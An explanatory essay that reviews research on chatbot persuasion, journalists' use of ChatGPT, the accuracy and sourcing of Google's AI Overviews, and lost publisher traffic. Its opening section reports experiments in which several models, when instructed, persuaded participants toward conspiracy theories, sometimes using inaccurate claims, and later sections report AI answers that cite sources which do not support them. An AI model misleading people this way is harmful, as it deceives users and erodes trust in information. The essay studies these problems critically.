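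Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive ones, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Models that make many claims in a conversation may be less accurate because they run out of good ones.

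Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for it or against it. With standard GPT-4o and 814 participants, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly, so the truth had no clear advantage. Correcting the false claims immediately afterwards brought belief below its starting level.

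In another experiment, with 818 people, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. The remaining increase is a reminder that someone can mislead with true facts by choosing which ones to include and leaving out context.

Developers' choices also made a large difference. In a final experiment with 1,272 people and four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to mislead and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favor by 24 percentage points, while conversations for it raised that share by less than nine points with every model.

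Together, the experiments count against the most pessimistic reading of *True Enough*, that evidence cannot change a committed believer's mind. They fit the book's account of fake experts better, since a steady supply of plausible facts seems to persuade people much as a white coat does. Prior beliefs still matter. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that, among American adults who used ChatGPT to assess claims about the climate, those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find what they read more credible.

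The experiments also leave selective exposure largely untested, because researchers recruited the participants and assigned them a chatbot. At home, people can close the window or ask a different chatbot. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people found the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theory more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Given a choice, they might well prefer it, like the smokers in the static study.

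## Chatbots as research tools, search engines and rivals to publishers

Four months after quizzing ChatGPT about lakes and vaccines, Manjoo was using it at work. In an April 2023 Times column, printed as *Already, ChatGPT Is Changing How I Do My Job*, they compared the chatbot to a jetpack and said it was buggy and sometimes crashed, but on a good day cut hours of work to minutes.

Manjoo described small writing tasks for ChatGPT. When two sections of an article didn't connect, a writer could paste both into ChatGPT and ask for a transition. Manjoo expected the suggestion to be mediocre, but thought even a bad idea could get someone unstuck. ChatGPT was better at finding words. Manjoo had first written that the jetpack "screams" when it works, knew the verb was wrong, and asked ChatGPT for alternatives. Its top suggestion was "soars".

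They were warier about facts. Manjoo liked the advice of Nicholas Carlson, the editor of the news site Insider, who had told his staff in a memo to trust ChatGPT as they would "a blabbermouth blowhard at a bar three drinks in" and to check everything. Carlson admitted in the memo that a chatbot had given him incorrect research for it. He suggested using such tools to find better sources, as one would use Wikipedia or the fact at the top of a Google results page.

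In Pro Rhetoric's *HackGPT, More Like* (2023), a critic who writes for speechwriters was unimpressed. The critic said that jetpacks presumably never caught on because they crash, and asked why a Times columnist needed help to think of "soars". The critic also suggested climbing out of the bathroom window instead of listening to the blowhard at the bar. While allowing that ChatGPT might become a useful research assistant, as Google had, the critic wanted to see one powerful example of it helping a serious writer.

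The examples are thin, but word-finding suits a chatbot better than this criticism implies. Manjoo could see at once that "soars" fit, and a bad suggestion would have wasted only a few seconds. But a false date looks the same as a true one, so the writer has to check it. If checking takes as long as finding the date without help, the window is the better choice.

### A research assistant with links

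Two years later, Manjoo was using ChatGPT for more of their work, as they showed in April 2025 on Claire Vo's podcast *How I AI*. Metacast's *How this former NYT columnist uses ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas, do research* (2025) transcribes the episode. Manjoo now wrote with two windows open, one for the draft and one for ChatGPT. OpenAI had by then added web search to the chatbot, which Manjoo said made it "sort of crucial" for working out what to write about.

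In one example, Manjoo asked ChatGPT for commentary on Donald Trump's tariffs, especially in favor of them, and then for comments from the car industry. It named people and linked to articles from Business Insider, the Detroit Free Press and Reuters. Gathering this material took about half a day when Manjoo was a weekly columnist. Manjoo thought ChatGPT was "maybe 80%" as smart as their research assistant at the Times, but instant and always available. They also showed it the first six or seven paragraphs of a draft and asked whether the point came quickly enough, though they didn't expect it to find holes in the logic.

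The links changed Manjoo's mind about using ChatGPT for facts. Without links, Manjoo said, it had been "really dodgy", because ChatGPT made things up and there was no way to tell where a claim came from. Now "if there's something that seems off, you can just check the sources." That is a weaker rule than Carlson's, because a plausible mistake, such as ChatGPT's choice of Lake Ontario as the smallest Great Lake, doesn't seem off. The host's written guide to the episode, *Farhad Manjoo's AI-Powered Writing Workflow for Research, Wordcraft, and Editing* (Vo, 2025), tells readers to open the cited pages and confirm the author, date and actual claim. This is good advice, but it goes further than Manjoo did on the podcast.

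People also tend to decide whether to check an answer by how confident it sounds. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz describes an experiment by Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and others. Participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. Nearly 90 percent relied on the reply when its opening sounded certain, and about 90 percent chose to look up the answer themselves when it sounded unsure.

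The tariff question raises a different problem, which Manjoo had written about for years. A columnist who plans to defend tariffs has good reason to ask who else has defended them, but a reader who just wants to hear that tariffs are good can type the same request. In their 2016 column, Manjoo complained that the internet supplies "facts" for nearly any position. ChatGPT can now collect them in one reply, and can collect the opposing ones as easily if someone asks. In an undated interview with Dixit in *ChatGPT for Writers*, Manjoo said that ChatGPT sometimes suggested counterarguments they hadn't considered.

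### Manjoo on what search engines bury

Manjoo's main piece on search predates ChatGPT by three months. *We might never know how much the Internet is hiding from us* (2022), a Times column that the Oman Observer reprinted, is about true information that few people come across. The main example is Dan Price, a Seattle chief executive who became famous in 2015 for paying all his employees at least $70,000 a year. Later that year, the reporter Karen Weise published a critical investigation of him, which included his ex-wife's accusations that he had been violent. Price called the article "baseless". He later gained hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers, and the bad news faded from public attention until Weise published a second investigation in 2022. Manjoo then clicked through to the first one and realized they had read it at the time and forgotten it.

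Manjoo blamed Google's preference for recent pages, among other things. In the fuller reprint by Asharq Al-Awsat, Manjoo described searching for Elon Musk and getting page after page about his latest controversies, with little about his earlier fights with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They thought the older stories were hard to find because Musk makes so much news, not because he was trying to hide them.

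Manjoo also blamed organized groups that flood social media to make someone look good or bad. Manjoo argued that technology companies have little reason to stop these groups, because the companies face weak competition and even bots count as activity on their sites.

Manjoo acknowledged that their evidence was one striking case and a few searches. They guessed that the Price story was extreme, and noted that people cannot list the stories they never see.

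The column is about links and social media posts and does not discuss AI search answers. Kevin Roose, not Manjoo, wrote the well-known Times columns on Bing's chatbot in February 2023. The evidence on how well AI search answers work also comes from other people. Manjoo's worry applies more strongly to these answers than to links, because a finished paragraph gives readers little idea of what it leaves out, while a page of links shows them that there are other sources.

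### How an AI search answer is made

The Dispatch's *Google Search’s AI Transformation, Explained* (2025) describes how Google's programs follow links across the web, record in an index what each page is about, and rank the pages by relevance, quality and reputation when someone searches. An ordinary results page lists links in that order.

An AI search engine turns the user's question into one or more searches and retrieves pages or passages that seem relevant. A language model receives these together with the question and writes a reply. The system then adds links, which in Google's AI Overviews often lead to a particular passage on a page. According to The Dispatch, only about half of the sources cited in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, match the top ten ordinary results.

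Retrieval helps because the model can copy a fact instead of guessing it. TechSpot reports that in Google's own testing, its Gemini 3 model hallucinated 28 percent of the time without search. That is about three times the error rate an outside test found for AI Overviews, though the two tests may not be comparable.

But the system can retrieve a bad page. TechSpot mentions a BBC journalist who published a blog post full of false information and found Google repeating it the next day. Good pages may also disagree with bad ones. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google, asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, answered 1987 instead of 1986. The sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself.

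The model can also misread a good page. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still answered that there was no record of his induction.

An early case combined several of these failures. In March 2023, James Vincent reported in The Verge that Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft had launched the month before, was telling people that Google had shut down its own new chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had said this about itself, and Bard had relied on a joke in an online forum. Bing had found a relevant article but treated a report of a false claim as evidence for it. Manjoo's method would have worked here, since anyone who opened the article could have seen where the claim came from. But they would have needed a reason to open it, and a company closing a product is not surprising news.

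### Testing AI Overviews

Google put AI Overviews at the top of its results page in 2024, and Ortiz reports that they passed two billion monthly users in 2025. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, to test their accuracy. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. It ran them in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. The share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent.

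The links were less reliable than the answers. Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi++, to compare every claim in an overview with the passages the overview cited, which it could do for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company reports that 39 percent of these were correct and fully supported, and that another 52 percent gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

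"Untrustworthy" is a harsh word for a correct answer with one unsupported detail. Oumi also couldn't see what text Google had given the model, so some claims it counted as unsupported may come from elsewhere on the same page. But the accuracy score covers only the question asked. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, one overview gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. A mistake like that in an extra detail would not lower the score.

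News reports, including The Decoder's, said that the share of correct answers with inadequate sources rose from 37 to 56 percent between the two rounds. Those numbers match figures in Webb's account, but there they are shares of all answers to a set of only 158 questions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but the 158 questions are those for which Oumi could collect usable overviews and citations in both rounds, and they may not resemble the rest.

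Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions are unlike real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. The wrong answers probably matter little, since Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. People at Oumi checked samples of the AI grader's verdicts by hand and found few mistakes, but one sample had only 25 overviews.

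The objection about real searches is stronger, because SimpleQA includes only questions that had already made one of OpenAI's models hallucinate. It is therefore harder than typical searches, such as those for opening hours or film casts. Sap told Ortiz that this criticism was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests are crucial because a company has a conflict of interest in judging its own product. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures.

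The most quoted number from the study is the least reliable. TechSpot reported that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which is a tenth of Google's hourly searches (about 571 million, or five trillion a year). But this assumes that every search shows an overview, and many don't. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what a 9 percent error rate would produce if half of all searches showed an overview. Both figures also apply the error rate from SimpleQA's hard questions to all Google searches, so the true number is probably lower, though even a tenth of Chandler's figure would be more than two million an hour.

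The test also doesn't show whether people would be better off without the overviews. As The Decoder notes, Oumi did not measure how often people find the right answer from ordinary links, and web pages contain mistakes too. Google has replaced Gemini 3 since February, so the overviews' answers may have improved, but the overviews' links may not have, because they got worse the last time the answers improved.

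### Fewer visits to the sources

Manjoo told Vo that with ChatGPT "you're not spending your time kind of just like reading the articles". That saves a writer time, but publishers depend on people reading their articles.

In On Point's May 2026 radio program *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described the old arrangement between Google and websites. Websites let Google copy their pages for free, and in return Google sent them visitors, to whom they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. If Google answers a user's question itself, it still copies the page but may not send the website any visitors.

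The best-known evidence for this comes from a Pew Research Center (2025) study of the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share their data. In March 2025, 58 percent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Across 68,879 searches, people clicked website links about half as often when a summary appeared, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025).

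Google called this "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent its traffic. It has a point about what the comparison can prove, because Google chooses which searches get a summary. If it picks questions with short answers, people might have clicked less on those anyway. A better test would show or hide the summary at random for the same question. Google could easily run one, but according to The Decoder, it had not released any figures of its own as of spring 2026.

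Germain also said that around 60 percent of Google searches now end without the user visiting another site. That figure alone is weak evidence of AI's effect, because Google was showing weather forecasts and sports scores on its results page long before 2024.

News sites are getting fewer visitors from Google. The Dispatch cites estimates by the analytics company Similarweb that these visits fell by 27.9 percent at CNN, 27 percent at the New York Post and 23.9 percent at Fox News between May 2024 and May 2025. AI is not the only possible cause. Some experts date the decline to 2022, when Google began to give more weight to first-hand experience, which favored sites like Reddit over news outlets. People may also have searched for more news in May 2024 than a year later because of the presidential campaign.

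Publishers' expectations have also changed. When Google and Microsoft were first testing AI search, a Times report excerpted by beSpacific said that many sites got at least half their traffic from search engines, and that Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and Vogue, had not yet seen any effect. By 2026 its chief executive, Roger Lynch, had told his teams to plan as if search traffic were zero. He said that in each of the previous three years, search traffic had fallen further than the company forecast. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, replied that every publisher is adapting to changes in how people use technology, and that Google remains committed to connecting them with the web.

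### Who pays for the reporting

If publishers lose visitors to chatbots, the chatbots' answers could eventually get worse too. Weise's second investigation of Dan Price drew on interviews with more than a dozen women. A language model can summarize it in a sentence only because the Times paid a reporter to find and interview them. That reporting costs the same whether ten thousand people read the article or a million. If most people read only the summary, the publisher earns less from each investigation and can afford fewer of them.

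An AI search engine would still have material to retrieve, but more of it would come from people who don't need to be paid, or who are paid by someone with a stake in the subject. Among the 5,380 sources Google cited in Oumi's test, Facebook was already the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Machine-written pages, which cost almost nothing to make, would also fill some of the gap.

The fall in visits is much better documented than any resulting fall in reporting. News organizations were losing money and staff long before AI Overviews, so it will be hard to tell how many future cuts are due to AI. Original investigations may also suffer less than routine articles. Edward Sturm, a consultant who helps businesses rank higher on Google, told The Dispatch that the sites most at risk are those that offer general information without a perspective of their own. But many publishers use the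 income from routine articles to pay for investigations, so losing that income can still threaten investigative work.

Publishers could also charge AI companies for using their work, and were already planning to seek payment when AI search was new. A large publisher with a famous archive can bargain or sue, but a local newspaper has less leverage, even though it may be the only source for what happened at last night's council meeting.
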